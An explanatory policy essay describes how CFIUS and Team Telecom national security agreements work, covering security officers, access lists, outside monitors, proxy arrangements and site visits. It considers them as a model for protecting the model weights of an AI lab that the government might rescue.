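# CFIUS mitigation agreements as a model for securing the weights of a rescued AI lab

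## What are CFIUS, Team Telecom and the agreements they impose?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of US government departments, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. If the committee finds a risk, it can send the deal to the President, who may block it. More often it lets the deal go ahead on conditions, which the companies accept in a binding agreement with the government. A smaller group of agencies called Team Telecom, led by the Justice Department, does much the same for foreign participation in telecommunications licences.

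Such a set of conditions is called a mitigation agreement. Officials call the fuller, negotiated kind a national security agreement. The shorter kind is a letter of assurance, in which a company writes down its commitments to the government. Government-approved officers inside the company, outside monitors and the threat of fines are supposed to make the company comply with either kind.

CFIUS, Team Telecom and their agreements developed in response to foreign investment, but the underlying problem is wider. A private company holds something that the government does not want a foreign power to get, and the government would rather not own the company or shut it down. AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, are in that position. If one of them ran out of money and the government rescued it, officials could attach security conditions to the money. CFIUS and Team Telecom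 have been writing roughly similar conditions for more than twenty years. Nobody seems to have worked out such a proposal in detail, so much of the case for or against it has to be inferred from these precedents.

### How a deal passes through CFIUS

CFIUS began in 1975 by monitoring foreign investment and coordinating policy on it. In 1988 Congress authorised the President to suspend or prohibit foreign acquisitions that threatened national security, and the President delegated the investigations to the committee. A 2007 act established the committee in statute and gave it express power to impose conditions. Treasury officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the committee had already been signing agreements under the government's ordinary power to make contracts (*Foreign Investment in the U.S.*, 2024). A 2018 act extended the committee's reach from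 takeovers to some minority investments and some purchases of land. The current law is in the U.S. Code as *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*.

CFIUS has nine voting members: the departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and the White House offices for trade and for science. The committee has jurisdiction only over "covered transactions", which are certain kinds of deals that involve a foreign person.

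Companies usually start a case themselves by filing with CFIUS. Most filings are voluntary, but the law requires them for some investments in businesses that produce critical technologies (a category that follows the US export control lists) and for some in which a foreign government holds a substantial interest. Other companies still have a reason to file, because clearance brings a "safe harbor", meaning that neither the committee nor the President will reopen the deal later unless the parties misstated something material or materially broke their mitigation agreement. If the parties don't file, an agency may find the deal and start a review on its own. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS said it had sifted through thousands of possible unfiled deals, looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine.

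The parties can file a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. After a declaration, the committee may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration alone, or begin a review itself. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If the committee still has concerns after the review, or needs more time, it opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances.

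A case can then end in several ways. The committee may clear the deal outright, because it sees no unresolved risk or because another law already deals with the risk. It may clear the deal with conditions, or the parties may abandon the deal. The committee may also refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. Presidents decided two of the cases filed in 2025, and in both they prohibited the purchase and ordered the buyer to divest. A prohibition is not always final. One of the agreements the committee adopted in 2025 came from a new review of a deal that a President had already prohibited.

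With the committee's permission, the parties can extend the timetable by withdrawing a notice and filing it again, which restarts the clock. They withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of those. According to CFIUS, they withdrew in most instances because the committee had told them that it saw a national security risk and they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. Bargaining over an agreement therefore regularly outlasts the statutory period. In the other ten cases the parties abandoned the deal, three times for commercial reasons and seven times because the committee either could not find conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions that the parties refused. Gaps in government funding caused further delay, stopping the clock on active cases for more than 120 days in total.

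A company close to insolvency cannot wait that long, so if officials wanted to use the CFIUS model in a rescue, they would probably need to draft the main terms beforehand.

### What an agreement must achieve, and when CFIUS uses one

CFIUS must base any conditions it imposes on an analysis of how the particular deal affects national security. According to its website, it must first determine that other laws don't give the government adequate authority over the risk, that the conditions would resolve the risk, and that they are "reasonably calculated" to be effective, to allow compliance to be verified, and to make monitoring and enforcement possible. GAO summarizes this last requirement as "effective, verifiable, and monitorable" and adds that the committee has to consider the long term.

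An agreement is effective if the risk goes away when everyone obeys it, verifiable if an outsider can find out whether they are obeying, and monitorable if the government can keep finding out, year after year, with the staff and access it actually has. If a company promises to keep certain servers in Virginia, an inspector can go there and look. If it promises that its engineers will never discuss a chip design with colleagues at the foreign parent, that might be just as effective if they kept to it, but an inspector would have a much harder time checking. Promises about copying digital files look more like the second example, and any agreement with an AI lab would contain many of them.

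The best-known use of mitigation is to clear a deal that would otherwise be too risky. The committee did this for 15 notices filed in 2025. It can also impose conditions during a review, when the deal has already closed and the investor might gain access to something sensitive before the committee decides. It used such interim measures in three cases from 2025, imposing them in two and negotiating them in the third. It can also set conditions on a deal that the parties are abandoning, so that the investor's exit does not leak technology or data. Seven abandoned deals had such conditions, two in mitigation agreements and five in the Treasury's letters permitting withdrawal.

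For a rescue, the interim use may be the most instructive of the three. Officials who had to save a lab over a weekend could first bar it from transferring the model or selling computing capacity to new foreign customers, then negotiate the full agreement afterwards. This is an extrapolation, because CFIUS's interim powers exist for reviews of foreign investment and would not automatically apply to a rescue.

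For each agreement, the Treasury names monitoring agencies, which check compliance after signing. Since 2019 it has named itself and at least one other agency, chosen for its knowledge of the subject. The Department of Energy, for example, might monitor a company whose technology its physicists understand.

### How many agreements there are

CFIUS handled 347 covered transactions in 2025, 207 of them filed as notices and 140 as declarations. The number of separate deals was lower, because a deal that the parties withdrew and refiled counts twice. The committee cleared 67 percent of the cases within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when the clock was stopped. It adopted conditions of some kind for 25 notices, about 12 percent of all notices, so most investors never face any.

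Mitigation agreements accumulate because they generally have no end date. GAO counted about five active agreements in December 2000 and almost 230 in December 2022. The total roughly quadrupled in the second half of that period. Treasury officials told GAO that the growth came from new legal authority in 2007, more filings in sectors tied to supply chains, and the wider jurisdiction that Congress granted in 2018.

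The growth has since stopped. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, hardly more than three years earlier. It had ended 23 during the year and materially changed four. The committee also clears a smaller share of notices on conditions than it used to. It cleared 15 this way in 2025, about 7 percent of the total. The law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* puts the share at about 15 percent for 2023 and 14 percent for 2022. The Trump administration announced in February 2025 that it wanted to stop using open-ended agreements for investments from foreign-adversary countries, but Dechert points out that the decline started before this administration took office and that the data cannot settle whether the policy contributed to it. Still, a proposal for a new family of indefinite security agreements would go to a government that has expressed some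 impatience with the existing ones.

### Team Telecom and the licence

Team Telecom began as an informal arrangement in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, asked the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments for their views on licence applicants with foreign owners. In 2020, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13913* made it a formal committee of the three departments, with the Attorney General as chair and fixed deadlines for its reviews. The committee is still usually called Team Telecom because its official name is very long.

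The FCC still starts the process by referring an application to Team Telecom. The application may concern international phone and data services, an undersea cable that lands on US territory, or a broadcaster or wireless carrier that wants more foreign ownership than the law normally permits. Team Telecom sends the applicant questions. Once the chair considers the answers complete, the committee has 120 days for an initial review, and the Director of National Intelligence supplies a written assessment of the threat. If the committee finds a risk, it first considers whether "standard mitigation measures", terms the agencies agreed on in advance, would address the risk. If they would not, the committee conducts a second assessment of up to 90 days.

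Team Telecom then advises the FCC to grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it on conditions. The FCC makes the decision, but it gives weight to the advice and waits for it. In August 2026, for instance, the FCC declined to act on applications connected with a fibre joint venture between T-Mobile and the investment firm Oak Hill Capital until Team Telecom had finished its review, as Broadband Breakfast's *Team Telecom Probes T-Mobile's $2B Oak Hill Fiber Deal* (2026) reported.

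Many of the same officials sit on both committees, and some deals go through both, in separate reviews. CFIUS reviews a transaction and all its elements, whereas the FCC, with Team Telecom's advice, reviews a licence to operate, as the Department of Justice explains in *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States*. Once CFIUS clears a transaction, the safe harbor protects it. A licence, however, continues for as long as the company is in business, and Team Telecom can vote to re-examine it for new risks even when the company has kept every promise. It can then recommend further conditions or revocation. The conditions themselves are part of the licence. The law firm Morgan Lewis drew that lesson in *First of Its Kind Enforcement Action Portends FCC's Expanded National Security Role* (2026) from the FCC's first settlement over a broken Team Telecom agreement.

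Conditions are also far more common here. In the fiscal year 2025 about 58 percent of the FCC's referrals needed mitigation, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget*. The department's National Security Division negotiated 23 new Team Telecom agreements that year and only two new CFIUS ones. It was monitoring 209 agreements at the end of the year. (That figure mixes the two programmes, so adding it to CFIUS's 234 would count some agreements twice.)

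The applicants include large American technology companies such as Google and Meta, which seek licences to land undersea cables. Team Telecom held what the Department of Justice describes as complex negotiations with these operators in 2024, then closed 20 cases involving new cables in 2025 without needing a second assessment for any of them. This may be a small encouragement for anyone who hopes to put an AI lab under similar terms, because later negotiations can borrow from a slow first one.

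An AI lab does not hold an FCC licence for its models, so in a rescue the government's money would have to provide the leverage that the licence provides in telecommunications. Unlike a licence, money is hard to take back once the government has paid it out.

### Why model weights are the thing to guard

The most valuable thing an AI lab owns is a set of files. A current AI model consists of a very large quantity of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step during training until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing capacity ("compute") and a great deal of money, but copying the weights takes neither. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without having paid to develop it.

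The lab also loses control of the copy. When customers use a model over the internet, the weights stay on servers that the lab controls or rents, and the lab can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy in someone else's data centre, and the new owner can retrain that copy to remove any restraints. Because a theft leaves the original in place, the lab may not notice for some time, and it cannot make the weights secret again when it does. A buyer has much the same power over the copy as a thief, except that a contract limits what the buyer may do, and the seller has to trust the buyer to honour it.

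US intelligence agencies judge that foreign governments are "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to obtain critical American technologies, according to an assessment included in CFIUS's 2025 report. The agencies name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and note that friendlier countries have also spied to obtain technology. The judgement concerns critical technologies in general, and the unclassified version gives no estimate for AI models. But governments that steal designs for lasers and chips would probably try to steal weights too.

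Financial trouble adds another risk, so a lab's weights may be least safe when it most needs a rescue. The lab may cut security staff early to save money, and it could raise cash by selling the weights or spare compute to foreign customers.

### What would count as a rescue, and whether one has happened

A rescue means government loans, guarantees or equity for a lab that could not otherwise cover its costs. Ordinary government contracts do not count, and neither does a government stake in a healthy company. By this definition, no government had rescued an AI lab by early December 2026.

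The argument over whether the government should ever rescue an AI lab dates mainly from November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a possible government "backstop" for the company's infrastructure spending and then withdrew the word. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, answered that there would be no federal bailout. He reasoned that the country had several leading AI companies, and if one failed, the others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

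Sacks's argument is good on the economy but weaker on security, because a failed lab's weights become an asset in its bankruptcy, and the people running a bankruptcy are supposed to get a good price. The government faced a similar problem when 23andMe, a genetic testing company that held the DNA data of millions of Americans, went bankrupt. The Justice Department filed a statement in the case that set out the national security reviews a foreign buyer might face. The buyer turned out to be American, and the department counts this as a success for its intervention. So a government that refuses every bailout may still have to decide who gets the weights.

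During 2026 the discussion shifted from bailouts to government ownership. In June, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that officials were interested in the idea. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) summarised a July Financial Times report that Altman was floating a plan for each leading AI company to give 5 percent of its equity to a US sovereign fund. *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (Reuters, 2026) placed the idea in the context of worries in Washington about the misuse of advanced models and about whether ordinary Americans would share in the industry's high valuations.

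That is not a rescue, because value would flow from the companies to the public. It could still matter for a later rescue, since the government would then be dealing with a company it partly owned. But the government would have more leverage in a rescue, because a lab that cannot pay its bills without the Treasury will find it hard to refuse a security agreement. A lab that donates shares while it is prosperous can attach its own terms or change its mind.

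## What do the agreements require a company to do?

Most CFIUS agreements are secret. The law requires the committee to keep confidential what companies tell it, including the fact that they have filed, so it publishes only a general list of the measures it imposed each year. Team Telecom agreements are easier to obtain. When the agencies want an agreement to become a condition of a licence, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, can file the signed text with the FCC. NTIA's *National Security Agreement* (2020), which binds Google and its partners in an undersea cable, became public as an attachment to such a filing. MLex's *NTIA doesn't object to US FCC approval of SES, Intelsat deal* (2025) reported another agreement, which the satellite operator SES had signed a few days earlier so that it could buy its rival Intelsat.

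Google signed a particularly detailed agreement with the Department of Justice in December 2021. The *National Security Agreement* concerns the Pacific Light Cable Network, an undersea cable that Google and Meta shared with a Hong Kong partner, Pacific Light Data Communications. The government was willing to license the routes to Taiwan and the Philippines but not the one to Hong Kong. The partner still owned four pairs of fibres in the cable, so much of the agreement covers how to share the cable with the partner while keeping the partner away from the equipment.

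The best outside evidence on CFIUS's own agreements, which are secret, comes from GAO auditors who read 19 of them. Seventeen required the company to hire people who met specific criteria, 16 gave the government rights of access and inspection, 11 required particular policies or procedures, and eight required an outside auditor or monitor. GAO warned that this sample cannot be generalised, and Treasury officials stressed that they tailor each agreement to its transaction. The counts show that such clauses are ordinary, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all agreements include, for example, a security officer.

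### The people who answer to the government

The company usually has to appoint a security officer, an employee who makes sure it follows the agreement from day to day. Some agreements also require a security director, who sits on the board and checks that the company's strategic decisions are consistent with the agreement. The board seat matters when a business decision, such as a joint venture or a new laboratory abroad, could create a security risk, because the security officer might not hear of it until after the board had voted.

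The company nominates candidates for roles such as security officer, and the monitoring agencies interview them and decide whether to accept them. The Department of Energy has a script for these interviews. Requirements vary from deal to deal. In one agreement that GAO read, the company had 14 days from the effective date to nominate a security officer. The candidate had to be a US citizen living in the United States, hold no other nationality, and be eligible for a Secret clearance, the middle of the three main levels.

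Google's cable agreement requires three officers. The security officer must be reachable by the agencies at all hours and, if they ask, appear in person within 72 hours, in a classified setting if necessary. The information security officer must know Google's networks and be able to raise risks with its executives, and the compliance officer is responsible for the agreement as a whole. Google had 30 days to nominate all three and the agencies had another 30 to decide, so two months could pass after signing before any approved officer was in place.

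Google must also give the agencies five days' notice, with documented reasons, before it dismisses one of these officers. The agencies can reject the replacement, but the clause does not let them forbid the dismissal.

The company pays the security officer's salary, but the officer is expected under the agreement to report any breach or suspected breach by the company to the government. *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements* (Brown and Moss, 2020) summarises a 2020 speech on this by John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division. Demers wanted security officers to have adequate resources, substantial independence to tell the government about problems, and a direct line to senior management. A company could formally provide all this and still ignore its security officer, which may be why some agreements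 add an outside monitor.

Google also has to train the relevant staff and contractors within 90 days of signing and every year after that, and tell them that they must report violations. It must promise in writing not to punish anyone who reports a violation to management or the government.

### Who may get in

Access clauses generally rely on a list of names. Google had to identify everyone who could enter the US part of the cable system without an escort. To add a name, it must notify the agencies, which have 30 days to review the person, and it may not let them in alone until the agencies approve. Everyone else needs an escort, and Google keeps a log of escorted visitors covering at least the previous 18 months. If Google urgently needs a repair crew to keep the cable running and cannot give notice, it may admit the crew but must explain why within ten days.

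The agreement also covers "logical" access, meaning access through a computer system, because many of the people who could do damage never go near the building. Google must screen anyone whose job could involve such access, at least by checking criminal and public records. It then sends the agencies a list that includes each person's nationality, place and date of birth, passport details and any service to a foreign government. The agencies can remove anyone from the list, and Google must then cut off that person's access immediately.

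An agreement may treat access by a company's own foreign employees as foreign access. Marlink, a satellite communications company, accepted a letter of agreement in 2022 that required it to notify the Justice Department at least 30 days before any foreign employee got access to specified US infrastructure and customer information, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The FCC's *In the Matter of Marlink, Inc* (2026) describes these terms as "strict controls on foreign-employee access". An international company could break such an agreement through a routine staffing change, such as moving the night shift of technical support to an office overseas, even if no information left the company.

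Contractors are harder to control, because the company that signed the agreement doesn't employ them. Nokia, the Finnish telecommunications equipment maker, handles this by writing its obligations into its contracts with suppliers. Nokia's *U.S. National Security Agreement and U.S. Carrier Compliance Standards* (2026) requires suppliers to screen the staff who will have access to sensitive information or US networks, and to rescreen them later. A supplier that holds such information on its own systems must be able to give Nokia's security officer the name and location of each person who used it, along with the time and the internet address they connected from. Nobody may connect to US networks from abroad without the security officer's written approval. Suppliers must report breaches within 24 hours.

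Nokia also bars people from three groups of countries in the US export regulations, including China, from seeing information about its US government customers. For some other information, the excluded countries depend on the telephone company whose network Nokia is servicing, so a supplier may have to apply several country lists.

CFIUS requires some companies to separate their computer networks from the investor's, because a list of names is of little use if the foreign parent's staff can log in to the network that holds the protected files. It also requires them to keep certain facilities, equipment and operations in the United States. Under Google's agreement, any operations centre that can configure the US equipment must be in the United States and run by screened staff.

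According to CFIUS, some of the agreements from 2025 also require advance notice and approval before foreign nationals visit the US business. The security officer, an outside monitor or the government gives the approval, depending on the agreement. Other agreements restrict communication between the business and its investor. An investor has ordinary reasons to ask how its investment is performing, so an agreement can rarely ban all contact, and someone has to decide what information can be shared. In one case that GAO examined, the company had to write a policy specifying which kinds of information it could share with the foreign buyer.

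Google's agreement allows it to give its Hong Kong partner data about the cable's finances only after the agencies approve it. Employees who deal with the partner receive written instructions and live training. Google must tell the agencies within 48 hours if it has reason to believe that the partner has tried to influence its management in a way meant to harm the cable's performance.

### What the company may transfer, move or buy

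A company with perfect control over visitors and employees could still send its own technology abroad, so CFIUS prohibits or limits the transfer of intellectual property, trade secrets and technical information. It may also require the company to describe any plan to move data to a new location and to go ahead only with the government's "non-objection."

The details of such a clause can matter a good deal to a company that needs quick decisions. Google's agreement sets deadlines for the agencies' decisions, mostly between 30 and 90 days. But Google may treat a missed deadline as approval only if the agencies had asked for more information and then let the extended period run out. The deadlines also stop running while the government is shut down for lack of funding.

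Suppliers and equipment go through similar checks. Google had to list the main electronic components on its route to Taiwan, with the maker and the model or version of each, and name every contractor that installs, runs or repairs them. It must give 30 days' notice before changing a contractor and 60 days' notice before bringing in a firm to help run the network. If the agencies disapprove of a component that is already installed, Google may not upgrade it or rely on it more. *SES, Intelsat deal clears Federal permissions* (Forrester, 2025) reported similar terms for SES, which would have to notify Team Telecom of changes to its satellite network, major purchases and new business partners.

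Several clauses in the Google agreement are meant to keep Google from getting around the others. Google may not connect its cable to Hong Kong, and it may not use its fibres in any other arrangement that amounts to "the equivalent of a direct fiber pair" to Hong Kong. It may not agree to give its partner a larger share of the cable, and the agencies must approve any amendment to the joint contract that increases the partner's rights. Google must also be able to cut off traffic to and from the United States within 24 hours of notice.

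The agreement is less specific about cybersecurity. Google must take "practicable measures" at least comparable to generally recognised industry standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It then writes a detailed policy, which the agencies approve or reject. This lets the policy change as security practice improves, without a new agreement. But the clause bases the requirement on what the company's industry already does, and does not specify what kind of attacker the defences should be able to stop.

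The government can also use an agreement to influence what a company sells and where it invests, as well as its security. Almost half the agreements that the Defense Department was monitoring at the end of 2022 addressed the risk that the government would lose a supplier. Such an agreement may require a company to keep selling to the government for a set period and to consult officials before it closes a product line. Google's agreement requires it to keep looking for more places in Asia to connect its network and to offer the agencies a progress briefing twice a year. The Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable* presented this diversification as one of the main purposes of Google's and Meta's agreements, alongside protecting Americans' data.

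CFIUS staff have also published a chart with sample measures for eight kinds of risk, ranging from disruption of infrastructure to unauthorised transfer of technology. The samples include periodic reviews of source code, separation of protected technology from other systems, and a ban on business ties with foreign actors of concern. The staff say these are only illustrations and that they may propose quite different terms, or none, in a real case.

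An agreement may also become outdated. If the agencies decide that the terms of Google's agreement no longer address the risk, Google's subsidiary must resolve their concerns "to the satisfaction of" the agencies. This promise is broad, but the text of the agreement can change only if all the parties sign, so in practice the agencies would have to negotiate.

### How far an agreement can shut out the owner

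Some agreements also change who governs the company. A foreign investor who controls a company can normally replace its board, and the new board can replace the people who enforce the rules, so access lists and locks are not enough on their own.

The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors that hold classified information, sets out a graded system of agreements in *Mitigation Agreements*. The system is separate from CFIUS, but CFIUS lists security committees, proxy agreements and voting trusts among the measures available in its own agreements.

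| Arrangement | When DCSA may use it | What the foreign owner keeps | What the foreign owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few shares to elect a director, for example 10 percent | Its shares and votes | Access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | The owner can appoint a director but does not control the company, for example with 25 percent | A seat on the board and a direct voice in the business | Access to classified information, with a committee of cleared directors overseeing security |
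| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | Board seats and the ordinary powers of an owner, under the eye of outside directors | The same, and the company itself may need a special government finding before it sees the most sensitive secrets |
| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | Legal title and a veto over five major decisions | Its votes, its seats on the board and routine business visits |
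| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | A veto over the same five decisions | The same, plus legal title to its shares |

The largest step is from the special security agreement to the proxy agreement. Under a special security agreement, the owner still has one or two directors on the board, alongside three outside directors, who are US citizens with clearances, and one or two cleared officers of the company. The owner can argue about products, budgets and strategy like any other shareholder, but it must stay out of classified and export-controlled work, which a committee of the cleared directors supervises.

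Under a proxy agreement, three US citizens with no earlier connection to the company or its owner take over the owner's votes. They join the board, have the sole power to elect its other members, and run the company without taking instructions from the owner. The company can then do any classified work it is cleared for, with no further restrictions because of its ownership. A voting trust works in almost the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the trustees.

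The proxy holders still need the foreign owner's approval to sell the company or a substantial part of its assets, pledge its shares, merge or reorganise it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. DCSA also requires the company to have the organisation and finances to survive independently of its owner. A company that needed the owner's cash to survive would not meet that requirement, and its proxy holders could not take it into bankruptcy without the owner's consent. A proxy agreement therefore seems to suit a healthy business better than one in need of rescue, although DCSA does not discuss that case.

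CFIUS can also give the government some of an owner's powers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) notes that mitigation may include a government veto over significant corporate decisions, as it did when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. A veto lets officials stop a particular decision, whereas proxy holders run the company. Officials need fewer staff to use a veto, but they have to recognise a dangerous decision when it comes up.

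### Why the definitions matter

What these clauses cover depends on the definitions at the front of the agreement. In Google's agreement, "Access" means the *ability* to do certain things, physically or through a computer, whether or not the person ever does them. These are reading or otherwise obtaining non-public information, adding or changing information, and altering the state of the equipment, for instance by turning it off or changing its configuration.

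Under this definition, an engineer in Singapore with a working password has access even if she never logs in. So does a technician who can restart a server but can't read anything on it. The company has to control what people can do, and it can't defend itself by showing that nobody used their access. A definition that covered only reading data would leave out sabotage.

"Affiliate" causes the opposite problem, because the Google agreement uses the word repeatedly without defining it. The agreement binds affiliates of Google that have control, access, influence or authority over the cable, and it bars affiliates of the Hong Kong partner from seeing Google's proprietary information about the project. A subsidiary that the partner fully owned would surely count. But the agreement gives no minimum shareholding or other test for deciding whether a company in which the partner held a fifth of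 the shares, or a separate business with the same chairman, would also count, so Google would presumably have to ask. Google's own obligations also take some care to work out, because the agreement applies mainly to a subsidiary, GU Holdings, and to the parent company only where it expressly says so.

Meta signed a parallel agreement for its part of the same cable. The Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* with Meta defines access the same way as Google's agreement, but its definition of the route to the Philippines leaves out equipment that Meta's subsidiary shares with Google's subsidiary. Google's agreement defines the route to Taiwan to include any shared equipment that the route needs. Google therefore appears to carry more of the responsibility for the shared equipment.

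The two agreements also differ on who counts as an outside service provider, which the agencies must approve before the provider starts work. Google's definition covers anyone other than GU Holdings who performs certain tasks on the network. Taken literally, that includes other parts of Google. Meta's definition covers firms that its subsidiary or an affiliate hires to do work the subsidiary or affiliate would normally do itself, so Meta's own staff can do that work without this particular approval.

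Ankura, a consulting firm that monitors companies under CFIUS agreements, says officials often leave such terms broad on purpose, because a company might reorganise to escape a precisely defined obligation. But the company and the government, or two departments of the company, may then interpret the same words differently. Ankura's example is a duty to notify the government before a vendor that supports software development gets access. The company has to decide what "supporting" development means before it knows which vendors to report. Ankura advises companies to write down their working definitions and show them to the monitoring agencies. It sells this kind of help, but the Google agreement suggests that the problem is real.

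A company also has to find where the protected information is. According to Ankura, information can get out in four main ways: through valid credentials, weak security, an authorised person who passes it on, or physical contact with a document or machine. If an agreement only forbids sending data to outsiders, controls at the edge of the company's network may be enough. If it limits access person by person, the company has to track each copy as employees email it, save it in shared folders or load it into a supplier's software. The search can take a long time, and Ankura recommends that companies protect the locations they know about while they look for the rest.

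## Who checks that the company complies?

The government learns about a company's compliance mostly from the company itself. The security officer reports to the monitoring agencies, and some agreements require the company to certify its own compliance. Colin Costello, a lawyer who was the intelligence agencies' main representative on CFIUS from 2016 to 2020, told MLex (2026) that companies report most violations themselves. Outside firms and government inspectors check some of this information.

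### What the company reports about itself

Monitoring often starts with a kick-off meeting, where the agencies introduce their team and answer questions about what the agreement means. The company then sends regular reports and answers the agencies' requests for information. It must report suspected violations as well as confirmed ones, because it could otherwise delay a report by delaying its own investigation.

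CFIUS expects security officers and security directors to stay in frequent contact with the agencies and to be available to meet them without anyone else from the company present. They are supposed to act in what they reasonably believe to be the national security interest of the United States. If another position they hold in the company conflicts with these duties, they must tell the agencies promptly. For instance, a security officer who also ran the IT department might have to report a failure by her own team.

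In November 2024 the Treasury issued a rule that lets CFIUS demand a wider range of information from third parties as well as from the parties to a deal, according to the law firm Fenwick's *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Oversight and Monitoring Remain Active Despite Decrease*.

Treasury officials told GAO that violations happen but are usually minor, such as a missed reporting deadline. They said most occur early, while the company is still writing its policies and fitting them into its business. This may be true, but the evidence is weak. The same officials said they had trouble counting violations, because agencies kept records differently and a single self-reported violation could turn out to be several, or none. A company also can't report a breach it hasn't noticed and may not report one it wants to hide, so honest mistakes are probably overrepresented among self-reported violations.

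### Outside monitors and auditors

An agreement may require the company to hire an outside firm as an auditor or monitor. An auditor determines whether the company complied during a defined period, while a monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the agencies. In one agreement that GAO read, the company had to pay for an initial audit, and the agencies could then demand another every year. In a different agreement, the company had to replace some software, and a monitor reviewed the work on site and reported on it periodically.

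The Justice Department expects companies to arrange some kind of independent verification. According to Brown and Moss, this may mean a monitor if the company is in a particularly specialised industry, such as technology.

Cook, Levesque and Shahid (2021) describe the monitor's work in *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements*. All three were senior managers at the monitoring firm Ankura, so their article is partly an advertisement. In their account, the monitor lists everything the agreement requires and identifies the policies, training, software and other controls meant to achieve it. It then decides how often to test each control, from just once to every week. For each round of tests, it gets evidence through the security officer, records whether the controls worked, and reports to the agencies. A monitor may also try to break into the company's systems,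 review source code, or use AI tools to search employees' messages for data they should not have sent.

They favour monitors because a monitor stays while officials and auditors change, and because a professional firm can assemble a team with the skills a particular company needs. They also think the company benefits, because the monitor can explain the business to officials and clear up misunderstandings early. They consider monitors especially useful where a company holds very sensitive technology or large amounts of sensitive data, since a single theft may do irreparable harm, and where its security programme is immature. An AI lab would certainly hold such technology or data, and some labs might also have immature security programmes.

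Cook and colleagues say another advantage of monitors is that they shift the cost of oversight from the government to the company. The company nominates the monitor, contracts with it and pays its fees. The monitoring agencies review the nominee's qualifications, can reject it, and can comment on its work plan.

The monitor has a conflict of interest because it is supposed to represent the agencies but depends on the company for its income. If it becomes known as strict, fewer companies may nominate it. But the agencies can reject nominees, which gives the monitor a reason to be thorough, because one that misses serious problems may not get approved again. A monitor also has some reason to keep finding problems, since a company with no problems might persuade the agencies that it no longer needs a monitor.

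The monitor's work also involves a conflict of interest. Cook and colleagues want the monitor to coach the company and help it choose its controls, and they say that the monitor can sometimes argue to the agencies for the company's preferred outcome. The monitor then has to judge controls that it helped to choose. Many firms in this business also advise companies. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), for example, advertises help with assessing deals and developing compliance programmes as well as audits and monitorships. This does not mean that it advises the companies it monitors, but a firm that monitors one company may hope to win advisory work from others like it.

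According to CFIUS, some agreements from 2025 have terms to ensure that conflicts of interest involving monitors, auditors, security officers and security directors are either avoided or disclosed to the agencies. Disclosure is the weaker protection, because someone still has to act on it. CFIUS's summary does not give the wording, so it's unclear whether, for instance, a monitor must wait some years before selling the company other services. Cook and colleagues wanted agreements to specify the monitor's responsibilities and required qualifications more fully, and recommended the Justice Department's procedure for selecting monitors in criminal cases as a benchmark.

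The agencies could hire the monitor themselves and still bill the company, which would at least stop the company from choosing its own monitor. There would be even less reason to let the company do the hiring in a rescue, because the government would be providing much of the monitor's pay anyway.

The Treasury seems to have had some reservations about monitors too. Its officials told GAO they were hiring more staff partly so that CFIUS could rely less on monitors. Defense Department officials responded that the whole committee should make that decision.

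### What happens on a site visit

Site visits let officials check what the company and its monitor have told them. Before a visit, the monitoring agencies coordinate with the company and draw up an agenda, so the company knows about an ordinary visit in advance. Some visits are virtual.

The inspectors look at the facilities, review records and systems, and follow up on earlier problems. They meet management and, if the company has them, the security officer and security director. They also interview ordinary employees, who may be able to describe daily practice when their managers describe only the policy. On visits in 2025, the inspectors checked door locks and computer permissions. The outside monitor or auditor sometimes takes part.

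The agencies often bring specialists from their own departments. Officials told GAO that these have included Navy engineers, Army chemists and Department of Energy physicists. The Defense Department took several technical experts on a visit concerning semiconductors. The Department of Energy can draw on its national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security on its cybersecurity agency, the customs service and the Coast Guard. The FBI helps to vet people, suppliers and policies. CFIUS therefore does not need to employ an expert on every technology, as long as some part of the government can lend one. It is less clear whether any part of the government could inspect the security of a lab's weights.

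Afterwards the agencies document the visit and tell the company what to fix. After one visit, they told the company to update a policy and its staff training.

### How often the inspectors come

The monitoring agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, or about one for every six of the 234 agreements and conditions active at the end of the year. According to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, they made 79 visits in 2024 and CFIUS had 242 agreements at the end of that year, or about one visit for every three agreements.

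The agencies choose where to go according to the type of risk, the complexity of the agreement and the company's record, so a company may be visited more or less often than once every three or six years. Treasury officials told GAO that a complicated agreement might need several visits a year and a simple one few or none. Some agreements are simple to check. If a company has promised to keep making a part the military needs, officials may only have to confirm that it still does. Agreements that protect data or information take more work because they usually add technical restrictions. An agreement with an AI lab would almost certainly take a lot of work to check.

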